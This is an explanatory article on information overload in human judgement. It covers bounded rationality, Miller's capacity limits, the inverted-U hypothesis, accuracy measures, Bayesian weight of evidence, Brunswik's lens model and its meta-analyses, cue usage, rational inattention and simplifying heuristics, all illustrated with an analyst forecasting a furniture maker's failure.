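# Information Overload and Judgement Accuracy: How People Combine Conflicting Signals

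## What information overload is and how accuracy is measured

Information overload occurs when a person has more information than they can process in the time available, and makes a worse judgement as a result. Researchers in psychology, accounting and management have studied it since the 1960s, often by giving people different amounts of information about the same kind of question and comparing their answers.

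In an invented example, a bank's analyst has until noon to estimate how likely a furniture maker is to fail within a year. The firm's cash has fallen for three quarters, but its orders are up. Its debt is high for the industry. A rating agency has just confirmed the firm's grade, a supplier complains of late payment, and two colleagues who know the firm disagree about the owner. Each of these is a signal, a piece of evidence that bears, or seems to bear, on the question. A cue is a signal that is one measured variable of a case, so the ratio of debt to assets is a cue but the supplier's complaint is not. The information load is everything the analyst has to process for this judgement. Processing capacity is the limit on how much the analyst can hold and combine at once. Forecasts of financial distress like this one make up a large part of the experiments that Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023)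 reviewed in *Information overload research in accounting*.

### Limits on what a person can process

Economic theory traditionally assumed a person with near-complete knowledge and the skill to compute the best course of action. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He wanted a theory of behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have. In the middle game of chess, for example, sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow roughly 10²⁴ legal sequences. By looking only for lines that led to clearly won positions, Simon cut the number to examine in two trial positions to fewer than 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates the name "bounded rationality" to 1957. Simon applied the same idea to attention in a 1971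 essay, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015).

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller collected several figures for human capacity. He described experiments in which listeners heard a tone and identified it from a numbered set. They never confused two or three tones, rarely confused four, and often confused five or more. Miller measured the results in bits, where one bit is the information a person needs to decide between two equally likely alternatives. Going from 2 tones to 14 raised the input from 1 bit to 3.8. The information in the listeners' answers matched the input up to about 2 bits and then levelled off near 2.5, which is equivalent to about six tones (2 to the power 2.5 is 5.7). The corresponding limits were 2.3 bits for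 loudness and 1.9 for saltiness.

The curve flattens and stays flat. Listeners with fourteen tones made many more mistakes than listeners with four, yet their answers carried no less information. The task had become harder, which by itself increases the number of errors. It also only loosely resembles the analyst's problem, since the listener has one signal and many possible answers. An experiment in which tones varied in both pitch and loudness is closer. If people could judge the two together as well as they judged them separately, they would have transmitted 4.8 bits of information, but they transmitted 3.1. Adding the second attribute increased the total information transmitted but reduced accuracy on each attribute.

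Memory has a different limit. People can repeat back about nine binary digits or about five short words, although five words carry far more information than nine digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory holds a certain number of "chunks", or familiar units, more or less regardless of how much information each contains. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits until he could recall about 40 digits at once. Popular accounts tend to merge the two limits into one rule about seven items, which Miller called a fundamental mistake. For the analyst, chunking matters more than the number, because someone who recognises five ratios as "a firm living off its suppliers" has less to hold in mind than a beginner who sees five separate ratios.

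### Overload as a shortage of capacity or of time

Roetzel (2018), in *Information overload in the information age*, found no widely used standard definition of overload. A thirteenth-century complaint about "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory", which Roetzel repeats from the historian Ann Blair, already pointed to limits of both time and memory. Researchers have based one definition on something like memory and another on time.

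Under the capacity definition, overload begins when the load exceeds what a person can process. Accounting researchers take this definition mainly from a 1967 book by the psychologists Schroder, Driver and Streufert. Under the time definition, which Schick and colleagues set out in 1990, overload begins when a person has more processing to do than they have time for. Hartmann and Weißenberger point out that this definition also widens the meaning of load to include everything that takes up the person's time, such as dealings with other people. Researchers can measure this load in hours.

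Suppose the analyst has twelve reports that take fifteen minutes each to read, and two hours until noon. Reading them all would take three hours, so the analyst is overloaded on the time definition. A deadline in the evening would remove that overload. On the capacity definition, the analyst may still be overloaded, because a person can read every page and still fail to weigh twelve conflicting reports against one another. The two definitions overlap in practice, since extra time lets a person take notes and work through the material in pieces. Even so, the time definition suggests a later deadline, while the capacity definition suggests fewer or better-organised signals.

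Roetzel combines them in a working definition, where the scarce resource can be personal, such as short-term memory, or belong to the task, such as time or budget. An auditor may read every voucher and be overwhelmed, or the team may have too many vouchers to read them all. Roetzel found that experiments with time pressure had modelled the first situation and neglected the second. The definition also counts contradiction and redundancy as features of a load, along with its amount and complexity. That seems right for the furniture maker, because four reports that conflict could easily take more work than eight that agree.

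Most of these definitions include worse judgement as part of overload, which makes "overload harms judgement" true by definition. An experiment can instead test whether accuracy falls once load passes some level, which might not be true for a given task.

Information overload in judgement is also distinct from having too many options, often called choice overload. Simon's formal model treats the available actions and the information about what each would lead to as separate elements. An analyst who reads forty reports to make a forecast about one firm has a single question to answer and a lot of information to weigh. A shopper choosing among forty jams, each labelled with a price, has many options but little information about each. The two problems can occur together, as when a lender compares forty firms on twenty ratios each. The analyst's forecast can be checked against an outcome within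 the year, but the shopper's choice depends partly on taste, so there may be no later outcome that proves it right or wrong.

### The inverted U

The best-known idea in this field is that performance follows an upside-down U, rising with information load to a peak and then falling. Schroder, Driver and Streufert proposed this pattern for what they called environmental complexity. In Hartmann and Weißenberger's account of the theory, that complexity depends mainly on the load, the diversity of the information and how fast it changes, and secondarily on the task's rewards and threats.

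The curve comes from an experiment that Streufert and Schroder published in 1965. They tested how abstractly people thought, which roughly means how readily they separate, compare and combine different sides of a question. They then formed separate groups of very high and very low scorers. The groups played a tactical game about invading an island and received different amounts of information. At each level of load, the experimenters counted integrations, or decisions that built on one another. To take an invented example, a group that takes a bay in order to land supplies there later has linked two decisions. The abstract thinkers made more of these links, but in both kinds of group the number rose with load, peaked at the same load and then fell.

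Later accounts of the 1967 work conflict on this last result. Streufert and Swezey (1985), in *Aspects of Cognitive Complexity Theory and Research*, wrote that the 1967 theory had expected complex thinkers to peak at a higher load, and that a 1978 revision moved the two peaks together. Yet Hartmann and Weißenberger quote the 1967 book as concluding that the best environment is the same for both. Perhaps the theory did not match the summary of the data. Either way, the 1965 curves have a common peak, so they give little support to the idea that abstract thinkers can take a heavier load before their planning declines.

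A more serious difficulty is that the vertical axis counts integrations, which are links between decisions. A link counts the same whether or not the bay was worth taking, so a group could score well with a long, coherent plan based on a false report. Hartmann and Weißenberger state that the level of integration has no definite relationship to the quality of a decision unless one also knows how relevant the information was. A judge who uses two good cues can do better than one who combines ten useless ones. Roetzel's inverted U, presented as the prevailing view of overload, instead plots decision-making performance, defined as the probability of reaching the best decision. The island game cannot support that version of the curve. Testing whether accuracy follows the same path requires experiments that score answers as right or wrong.

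Streufert's later theory predicts different curves for different measures. Streufert and Streufert (1982), in *Effects of Load Stressors on Performance in a Multidimensional Visual-Motor Task*, kept the inverted U for strategic behaviour only. For simple responses, where one stimulus calls for one reaction, they predicted a curve that climbs with load and then levels off, much like Miller's. The steepest climb comes shortly after strategy begins to decline, as if people stop planning and start answering messages one by one. To test load in a simpler setting, they built a video game similar to Pac-Man. Twenty-five men steered a scoop through passages to collect squares while avoiding two, four, six or eight moving dots. Hitting a dot counted as an error, and a separate strategy score rewarded routes that saved a trip back later. A single total would have hidden which kind of performance had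 changed. They reported load effects considerably similar to those in complex decision tasks.

### Scoring a judgement

Accuracy is how closely judgements match the true answer or the later outcome, and researchers measure it in several ways. To see how these measures differ, suppose three analysts judge the same ten firms, five of which later fail. Analyst A gives five firms an 80% chance of failure, and four of them fail. A gives the other five a 20% chance, and one fails. Analyst B divides the firms into the same two groups but gives them chances of 100% and 0%. Analyst C gives every firm a 50% chance.

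| Measure | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 80% | no calls to score |
| Correlation with outcome | 0.6 | 0.6 | undefined |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Average confidence / share correct | 80% / 80% | 100% / 80% | 50% / 50% |

The hit rate is the share of judgements that are correct. It is simple but can overstate a person's skill. If only two firms in a hundred fail in a typical year, a person who reads nothing and always answers "will survive" scores 98%.

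Correlation with the outcome runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the judgements rise and fall with the outcome. It suits numerical forecasts but doesn't detect a constant error. If an analyst forecasts sales growth of 12, 14 and 16% for three firms that in fact grow by 2, 4 and 6%, the correlation is 1, even though each forecast is ten percentage points too high. Correlation also doesn't detect the difference between A and B, because B's numbers are A's numbers stretched.

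The Brier score reflects that difference. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Eight of A's forecasts are off by 0.2, which contributes 0.04 each, and two are off by 0.8, which contributes 0.64 each. The total is 1.6, or 0.16 per firm. B has eight perfect forecasts and two that are off by 1, for an average of 0.20, which is worse than A's score because B was certain in the two cases it got wrong.

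Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove correct. A is 80% confident in each call, counting a 20% chance of failure as an 80% chance of survival, and gets 80% right. B claims certainty and also gets 80% right, so B is overconfident by 20 percentage points. C is perfectly calibrated but has told the bank nothing about which firms to avoid, so calibration needs to be paired with a second measure. Hartmann and Weißenberger classify calibration under self-insight, along with confidence and the feeling of overload, and accuracy under decision quality.

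When nobody knows the right answer, or it will arrive years too late for the study, researchers may instead measure agreement between judges, which the accounting literature calls consensus. Disagreement limits how accurate judges can be on average. If two analysts give opposite yes-or-no answers on 30 firms out of 100, one of them must be wrong each time, so between them they make at least 30 errors in 200 judgements and their average hit rate cannot exceed 85%. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy. A and B agree on all ten firms and are wrong about the same two. Under a heavy information load, a team of analysts might all rely on the same striking headline and agree more closely than before, while their forecasts get worse.

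## How conflicting signals should be combined

To say that someone combined evidence badly, one needs a standard for combining it well. Probability theory has one for questions with two possible answers. The furniture maker from the opening example will either fail within the year or survive. Write H for failure and E for a signal, such as three quarters of falling cash. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of failure once the analyst has seen the signal:

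P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the signal in a firm that is going to fail. The same formula works for survival, with "not H" in place of H. Dividing the formula for failure by the formula for survival cancels P(E) and leaves a simpler rule:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds are the probability of failure divided by the probability of survival, so a 75% chance of failure means odds of 3. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the firm will fail divided by its probability if the firm will survive. A ratio above 1 favours failure and a ratio below 1 favours survival. A signal with a ratio of exactly 1 is irrelevant.

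A second signal multiplies the odds again, provided the signals are independent given the answer. This means that one signal does not help to predict the other among firms that fail, or among firms that survive. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds of failure. Falling cash is four times as common in firms that fail as in firms that survive, complaints from suppliers twice as common, and rising orders a third as common. The odds become 1 × 4 × 2 × 1/3, or 8 to 3, a 73% chance of failure.

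Signals that corroborate each other can justify a higher probability together than any of them does alone. Falling cash and a supplier's complaint, for example, together justify 89%. Averaging can't produce this result, because an average is never higher than its highest part. Yet people often do something close to averaging what each signal implies alone, which for all three signals (80%, 67% and 25%) gives 57%.

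The starting odds matter as much as the signals. If the chance of failure starts at 2%, the same three signals raise it only to about 5%.

### Adding up the evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good calls the logarithm of this factor the weight of evidence, and states the rule that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. Good worked with Alan Turing in 1941 on breaking German ciphers, and the codebreakers added up evidence in this way. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds. A tenth of a ban, the deciban, is a factor of about 5/4, which Good considers roughly the smallest difference in evidence that a person can perceive. The analyst's three signals are about +6, +3 and −5 decibans, which add up to about +4.

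Conflicting signals need no special treatment on this scale, because signals that point in opposite directions subtract from each other. The order in which the analyst hears them doesn't affect the total. An analyst whose strong evidence on both sides cancels out should therefore report the same probability as an analyst with no evidence, though this may seem odd.

Signals can also conflict when nothing has gone wrong. Good gives the example of a die that is either fair or loaded so that a six comes up a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded (+3 decibans), and each other number multiplies them by 4/5 (−1 deciban). If the die is fair, about one throw in six will still point quite strongly the wrong way. On average, though, each throw moves the total about 0.3 decibans towards the truth.

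Turing proved the general version of this in 1941, showing that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative. A judge who uses the correct likelihood ratios can therefore expect to gain from an extra signal, or at worst to gain nothing. So if people become less accurate when they receive more signals, and the drop isn't due to chance, the cause must lie in how they process the signals or in wrong assumptions about them. Good adds that although judges can always expect new information to benefit them, someone who knows more may have reason to expect that it will mislead them.

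### When the standard is hard to apply

This calculation gives the wrong answer if one signal merely repeats another and each is counted in full. Suppose two suppliers complain of late payment, but the second is repeating what the first said at a trade fair. Multiplying by 2 twice would count the same complaint twice. The ratio for the second complaint should reflect that the analyst has already heard the first, so here it is 1.

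Reports can also be wrong. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe a physician who bases a diagnosis on the condition of a patient's lungs but has to infer that condition from the sound of a thumped chest. Errors in that inference weaken the evidence for the diagnosis. In a hypothetical example, 80% of firms that fail pay late, compared with 20% of firms that survive, so late payment has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the analyst relies on an informant who is right about late payment only three times in four, the ratio for the informant's report falls to 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9.

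The right way to combine signals can depend on how the source of a signal decides what to report. McKenzie's chapter in the *Handbook of Cognition* discusses a well-known problem about a cab in a hit-and-run accident. Of the cabs in the city, 85% are green and 15% are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' theorem gives odds of 15/85 × 4, or a 41% chance that the cab was blue. The median answer in experiments is 80%, which psychologists have usually treated as an error. But the 41% figure depends on the witness behaving the same way on the street as in the court's test, where the two colours were equally common. A witness who knows that most cabs are green might say "blue" only when very sure. Michael Birnbaum calculated in 1983 that if the witness made the best possible use of that knowledge,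 the chance that the cab was blue would be 82%.

Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, argued that any optimal answer depends on assumptions about the environment. Their example was the carmaker Chrysler, which had just made large losses. The best forecast was a partial recovery if the losses came from a bad year in a stable business, but even larger losses if they were a sign of deteriorating management. The benchmark is therefore safest in experiments where the researcher built the environment and knows the true likelihood ratios. It can still be useful elsewhere, and Einhorn and Hogarth did not think that bad benchmarks explained most of the errors psychologists had found.

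### Why extra signals bring shrinking gains

Many judgements are numerical, such as a forecast of next year's sales, and many signals are cues that vary by degree. In these cases, the natural standard is the best weighted sum of the cues, which is similar to adding up weights of evidence. The correlation between that sum and the outcome measures success.

Take k cues that each correlate r with the outcome and ρ with one another. Since no cue is better than any other, the best weights are equal, and the judge can simply add the cues up in standard units. The sum has a covariance of kr with the outcome and a variance of k + k(k − 1)ρ. Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives the squared correlation:

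R² = kr² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose each cue has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome (r) and 0.3 with every other cue (ρ). Going from one cue to five raises the combined correlation with the outcome from 0.30 to 0.45, but going from ten to forty raises it only from 0.49 to 0.53. However many such cues are added, the correlation can't exceed 0.55. Ten uncorrelated cues with the same r would reach 0.95.

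Each new cue mostly repeats information in the others, so forty of these cues are about as useful as three uncorrelated ones. Similarly, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of sources with correlated errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The formula also shows that, if all cues are equally valid, a set whose members often disagree from firm to firm is more useful than one whose members nearly always agree. Five cues with a ρ of 0.8 give a correlation of only 0.33, barely better than one cue.

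### The lens model

These formulas describe an ideal judge. To see where real judges fall short, psychologists use Egon Brunswik's lens model. Brunswik developed it to study visual perception, taking the image of a lens from his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that people cannot directly observe what they are judging and see it only through a set of imperfect cues. One side of the lens represents how strongly each cue relates to the truth, and the other represents how strongly it relates to the person's judgement.

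Kenneth Hammond applied this to clinical judgement in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists each estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47. That figure alone doesn't show whether the psychologists used the four features badly or the features contained little information about IQ.

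The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, separates these possibilities. A researcher fits two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the truth and one predicting the person's judgements. Then:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- Accuracy is the correlation between the judgements and the truth.
- Rₑ is the predictability of the world, or how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. It is the same quantity as R in the formula for correlated cues.
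- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the person weights the cues in the same proportions as the world does.
- Rₛ is consistency, or how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the person's own judgements.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It picks up skill that a weighted sum misses, such as using a cue the researcher left out.

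C is usually small, so accuracy is roughly the product of the other three. Even with perfect weights and perfect consistency, a person's accuracy can't exceed Rₑ unless they know something the regression doesn't include.

Rₛ measures consistency only to the extent that people's rules are close to weighted sums. A person who gives different answers to the same case on different days will have a low Rₛ, but so will a person who reliably follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as "ignore debt unless cash is falling".

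### What the meta-analyses found

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) collected these statistics from 78 papers covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version (2008) uses a slightly different set, 249 environments from 86 papers, and reaches the same broad conclusions. In the 2007 version, accuracy averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, matching 0.81 and consistency 0.80. Imperfect predictability, matching and consistency therefore each reduce the typical judge's accuracy by about a fifth.

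A regression that predicts a person's judgements uses that person's own weights, right or wrong, but applies them the same way every time. Comparing its accuracy with the person's therefore shows how much accuracy is lost to inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that these models would have an average accuracy of 0.64, against 0.55 for the people. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that such models do better than the judges they imitate.

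The average of 0.55 probably overstates the accuracy of everyday judgement. Most of the environments let people practise over many trials, and accuracy was 0.60 in those and 0.44 in the rest. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left out studies with practice or feedback and found an average of 0.39, or 0.45 after correcting for measurement error and similar problems. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. In one study of weather forecasting, temperature forecasts correlated 0.96 with the actual temperature, while the correlation for precipitation forecasts was 0.71 to 0.74. Judgements in psychology, such as predicting which patients would become violent, averaged 0.22.

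For information load, the most relevant comparison in Karelaia and Hogarth is by number of cues:

| Number of cues | Predictability | Matching | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| More than 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

People with more than three cues weighted them less well, but were no less consistent. The drop in accuracy from three cues to more than three was not statistically significant. These comparisons are also between studies with different tasks, rather than between versions of the same task with more cues added. Predictability is about the same in every row, whereas adding cues to a single task can only raise it or leave it unchanged. The "more than 3" row also groups tasks with four cues and tasks with twenty.

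Redundancy is hard to separate from these differences. Cues were uncorrelated in 80% of the tasks with three cues, but in 15% of those with more than three. Once Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for the number of cues and for predictability, redundancy had no significant effect on accuracy, although matching was still worse when cues overlapped. That is a little surprising, since wrong weights do less damage when cues are correlated. Karelaia and Hogarth warn that the method may misrepresent such tasks, because people may use one cue for one case and a similar cue for the next, which a regression with fixed weights can't capture.

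### How an inverted U can arise

As correlated cues accumulate, each new one raises the ceiling on accuracy by less. If people also become less consistent as the load grows, the product of the ceiling and their consistency can rise and then fall. The table below uses the cues from the earlier calculation, with r and ρ both at 0.3, and invented values for consistency. It assumes that the judge's weights match the world perfectly and that C is zero.

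| Number of cues | Best possible correlation | Consistency (invented) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

With forty cues, this judge does about as well as a perfectly consistent judge would with two.

A small drop in consistency can make accuracy fall as cues are added, because the extra cues help so little. Going from ten cues to forty raises the ceiling on accuracy by 8%, so accuracy falls if consistency drops from 0.85 to below 0.79. Where accuracy peaks depends on the cues as well as the person. If the cues were uncorrelated, the same judge's accuracy would go from 0.64 with five cues to 0.81 with ten, and would still be rising steeply at a load where accuracy in the table has already begun to fall. An experiment that finds a peak at some number of cues has therefore not measured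 a fixed limit on processing capacity.

Whether consistency falls this way is uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues, citing a 1992 review by Lee and Yates, say that the number of cues affects how consistent people are, but Karelaia and Hogarth found no relationship across studies. Their results suggest that matching is the weaker point. A drop in matching would reduce accuracy just as much as a drop in consistency, because both enter the equation in the same way. If matching fell from 0.88 with three of these cues to 0.71 with ten, the loss would slightly exceed the gain from the seven extra cues.

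A flat accuracy curve is harder to interpret than a falling one. If people are about as accurate with forty cues as with ten, they may have been too overloaded to use the other thirty, or the extra cues may only have been redundant. Even a judge with perfect weights and perfect consistency would improve only from a correlation of 0.49 to 0.53. For one person judging 88 cases, the average in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, the standard error of a correlation of about 0.5 is roughly 0.08, twice that improvement.

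Accuracy that stays the same as cues are added can hide a real loss in how well people use them. A judge who achieves a correlation of 0.43 with both five cues and forty may have gone from 95% of the best possible correlation to 81%. Researchers can detect this loss by calculating the best possible correlation at each load and comparing people's accuracy with that, instead of with their own accuracy at a lighter load.

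## Which signals people use and which they ignore

An analyst with forty ratios on a firm may base a forecast on five. Cue usage is the number or share of available cues that measurably affect a person's judgements. Researchers estimate it mainly by regression or by recording what people look at.

### Measuring cue usage

Some researchers regress a person's judgements on the cues, which is the person's half of the lens model, and count a cue as used if its weight differs significantly from zero. The cues need to be uncorrelated, since otherwise researchers can't tell which of two similar cues the person relied on. Real firms' financial ratios are correlated, so researchers studying bankruptcy predictions invent firms whose ratios are not. Hartmann and Weißenberger note that researchers then can't check whether the predictions are accurate, because an invented firm has no real outcome to compare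 them with.

Whether a weight is significant depends on the number of cues and the person's consistency, as well as on attention. Suppose an analyst judges 40 firms, gives every cue the same weight, and has a consistency (Rₛ) of 0.8. With four cues, each has a standardised weight of 0.40, and the regression will usually detect all of them. With eight cues, each weight falls to 0.28, which is close to the significance threshold of about 0.22, so the regression will miss two of the eight on average. If the analyst's consistency also falls to 0.7, the regression will miss about four, even though the analyst still uses all eight.

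The other method, process tracing, records which items a person selects or views, for example on a screen that hides each ratio until the person clicks. It works with real firms and overlapping cues. But a person can read a report and give it no weight, so process tracing measures what people looked at, which may be more than they used. Some researchers instead count what participants can recall afterwards, or ask them which cues they used.

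### Cue usage as information load grows

Chewning and Harrell (1990), in *The effect of information load on decision makers' cue utilization levels*, used regression in a task about financial distress. Hartmann and Weißenberger report that one group of participants used significantly fewer cues when they had eight than when they had six, and did not notice the change. The other participants used more cues at each higher load. The two extra cues apparently led the first group to ignore some of the others.

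But Chewning and Harrell sorted people into the two groups by their cue usage, the same measure that showed the decline. Counts of significant weights are noisy, so some people's counts will fall by chance when they go from six cues to eight, and a group made up of those people will show a decline. The overloaded group also became less consistent at eight cues, as we would expect if they really were overloaded. However, Chewning and Harrell measured consistency by how well the same regressions fitted, so this result adds little independent support.

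Most of the other studies found a decline in the share of cues used, which is a weaker result. Someone who goes from using five of six cues to six of ten is using more information, even though the share has dropped from 83% to 60%. In 1983 Shields traced what people selected from performance reports and found that as the load grew, they selected more items but a smaller share of those available.

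Using regression, Stocks and Tuttle (1998) and Tuttle and Burton (1999) both found that people used a smaller share of the available cues as more were added. Participants in Tuttle and Burton's study estimated stock prices under a clear rule, and extra cues did not make them less consistent. Falling consistency therefore can't explain the drop in that study, but participants might have spread their weight over more cues, making each cue's effect harder for the regression to detect. Paying participants for performance made them slower and more accurate, which suggests that people ignore some information because using it takes effort, not only because they have reached a fixed limit.

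Working together may also help. Stocks and Harrell found in 1995 that groups used more cues as the load grew, while individuals did not.

People have limited insight into which signals they use. Stocks and Tuttle's participants reported using more cues when they were given more, and the weights they reported then matched the regression weights less closely. *Digital Identity*, a study of how people judge hosts in the sharing economy, cites earlier findings that people report using many cues but accurately use only two or three at a time. Its own participants rated hosts about the same whether they chose three pieces of information to see or saw all seven. Perhaps they could take in only three, or perhaps the three they chose covered most of what they wanted to know.

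### Making up one's mind early

People also expect to need more information than they do. Klein and O'Brien (2018), in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, showed participants up to 40 paintings in one style, which differed only in simple colours and shapes. Some looked at the paintings one by one and indicated when they had decided whether they liked the style. Others predicted how many they would need to see. They predicted 16.3 paintings on average, but the people who looked needed only 3.5. Lack of information about the paintings can't easily explain the gap, because the predictors had already seen a collage of all 40. Impatience can't easily explain it either, because the people who looked had to view all 40 no matter when they decided.

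Another of their experiments is closer to the analyst's problem. Participants learned a student's grades one at a time, all of them low, and stopped when they had seen enough to conclude that the student was bad. Across this and four similar judgements, such as a neighbour's character or an athlete's ability, they stopped after an average of 3.5 pieces of unfavourable evidence, whereas other participants had predicted 5.3. When the evidence was favourable, participants stopped after 3.4 pieces on average, compared with a prediction of 5.5.

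The evidence in these judgements all pointed the same way, and a student with alternating high and low grades might hold people's attention for longer. Stopping after three or four identical grades isn't obviously a mistake, and O'Brien acknowledges in Chicago Booth's *Why people make up their minds sooner than they realize* that people sometimes need very little information to judge accurately. The experiments do show that people overestimate how much information they will use in making up their minds, which could lead them to collect too much. Participants in a five-day trial of a daily email, for example, overestimated how much each later day would add to their opinion.

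Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments from one journal and found a significant effect in the original direction in 14. Their replication of Klein and O'Brien's work had 214 participants. They list the original sample as 207, which matches the paintings experiment. The entry *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* in FORRT's replication database records the replication as a success. The project tested only one finding per paper, so the result about grades still rests on the original data.

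### Attention as a budget of bits

In the economic theory of rational inattention, ignoring available information can be the best choice. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of limited capacity, measured in bits, the unit Miller used for tones. κ (kappa) denotes the number of bits that a judgement can carry about the world. People can't process everything, but they can choose what to attend to, and Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023), in *Rational Inattention*, argue that this choice largely determines what they know when they act.

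Take a yes-or-no question with even odds, such as whether a shaky firm will fail. Settling it completely requires one bit. If the analyst answers correctly with probability p, whichever answer is true, the judgement carries

I = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here H(p) is the uncertainty that remains. A guess (p = 0.5) carries no information, and a certain answer carries one full bit. If κ is half a bit, the analyst can be right at most about 89% of the time, the p at which H(p) = 0.5. If the analyst divides the half bit equally between two such questions, each gets a quarter of a bit and the maximum accuracy falls to about 79%. With four questions, it falls to just over 70%.

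Dividing attention between the two questions still gives higher average accuracy here than concentrating on one, because the first small amount of information about an open question improves accuracy the most. An analyst who uses the whole half bit on one question and guesses the other averages about 70% accuracy across the two, compared with 79% for an analyst who splits it.

How much a given amount of information improves accuracy depends on the prior odds. If a firm has a 2% chance of failing, learning its fate for certain would take only 0.14 bits on average, but would raise accuracy by only two percentage points over predicting survival with no information. If the odds were even, 0.14 bits would raise accuracy from 50% to 72%. An analyst who minds both kinds of error equally should therefore read about the firm with even odds and mostly ignore news about the safe one. A bank that loses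 far more from a missed failure than from a false alarm would give the safe firm more attention.

Even the best use of limited attention leaves some randomness in people's choices. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) applies the theory to choices among separate options. It finds that, under fairly simple assumptions, people pick better options more often but not always, with probabilities that follow the logit formula economists already use to model household choice. So an analyst who gives different answers about the same firm on different days may be making good use of a small κ, although this counts as inconsistency in the lens model.

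People with a small κ may still use many cues. Half a bit of information could come from one signal with a likelihood ratio of about 8 or from many weak ones. The theory assumes that people divide their attention as if they knew what each piece of information was worth. There is some reason to doubt this, because Klein and O'Brien's participants misjudged how much information they would need even after seeing a sample.

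### Four simplifying rules

Psychologists have tried to describe what people do instead of weighing everything.

Satisficing is Simon's term for setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. A lender might decide to fund the first applicant whose debt is below half its assets and whose cash is stable. The lender looks at applicants in the order they arrive and never finds out whether a later one was better.

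Elimination starts with all the options and removes them one cue at a time. A lender with forty applicants first drops every firm with high debt, then every remaining firm with falling cash, and continues until one is left. A firm that barely fails on debt is dropped even if everything else about it looks good.

An analyst who gives every signal equal weight counts the signals on each side. The analyst needs to know which way each signal points but not how much it matters.

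Take-the-best compares two options. The analyst ranks the cues by reliability, checks the most reliable one, and moves to the next only if the two options are the same on it. The first cue on which they differ determines the choice.

Suppose the analyst has to say whether the furniture maker or a toy maker is more likely to fail. The table lists five warning signs, with the most reliable first.

| Warning sign | Furniture maker | Toy maker |
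|---|---|---|
| High debt | yes | yes |
| Falling cash | yes | no |
| Late payment | yes | yes |
| Falling orders | no | yes |
| Recent downgrade | no | yes |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** |

An analyst who weights the signs equally picks the toy maker as more likely to fail, because it has four warning signs and the furniture maker has three. Using take-the-best, the analyst finds a tie on debt, moves on to cash, and picks the furniture maker without looking at the remaining three signs.

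Which answer is better depends on how strong the signs are. Suppose the signs are independent given the outcome, and falling cash multiplies a firm's odds of failure by 4. If falling orders and a downgrade each multiply the odds by 1.5, together they multiply them by 2.25, so the furniture maker is in more danger. If they each multiply the odds by 2.5, together they multiply them by 6.25, so the toy maker is in more danger. Take-the-best agrees with full weighting whenever each cue outweighs all the later cues combined. Psychologists call such weights non-compensatory, because later cues can't make up for an earlier one.

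### Choosing a rule by effort and accuracy

Payne, Bettman and Johnson proposed that people choose among such rules by weighing the effort a rule takes against how accurate they expect it to be. *On ignoring scientific evidence* (Hogarth, 2006) describes their 1993 simulations, in which they measured effort by counting mental operations. For the two firms above, take-the-best needs four readings and two comparisons, or 6 operations. Equal weights needs ten readings, eight additions and one comparison, or 19 operations. Full weighting adds ten multiplications, for a total of 29. On this account, an analyst with a hundred pairs to compare before noon has good reason to use a rule that requires fewer operations than the rule used by an analyst with one pair.

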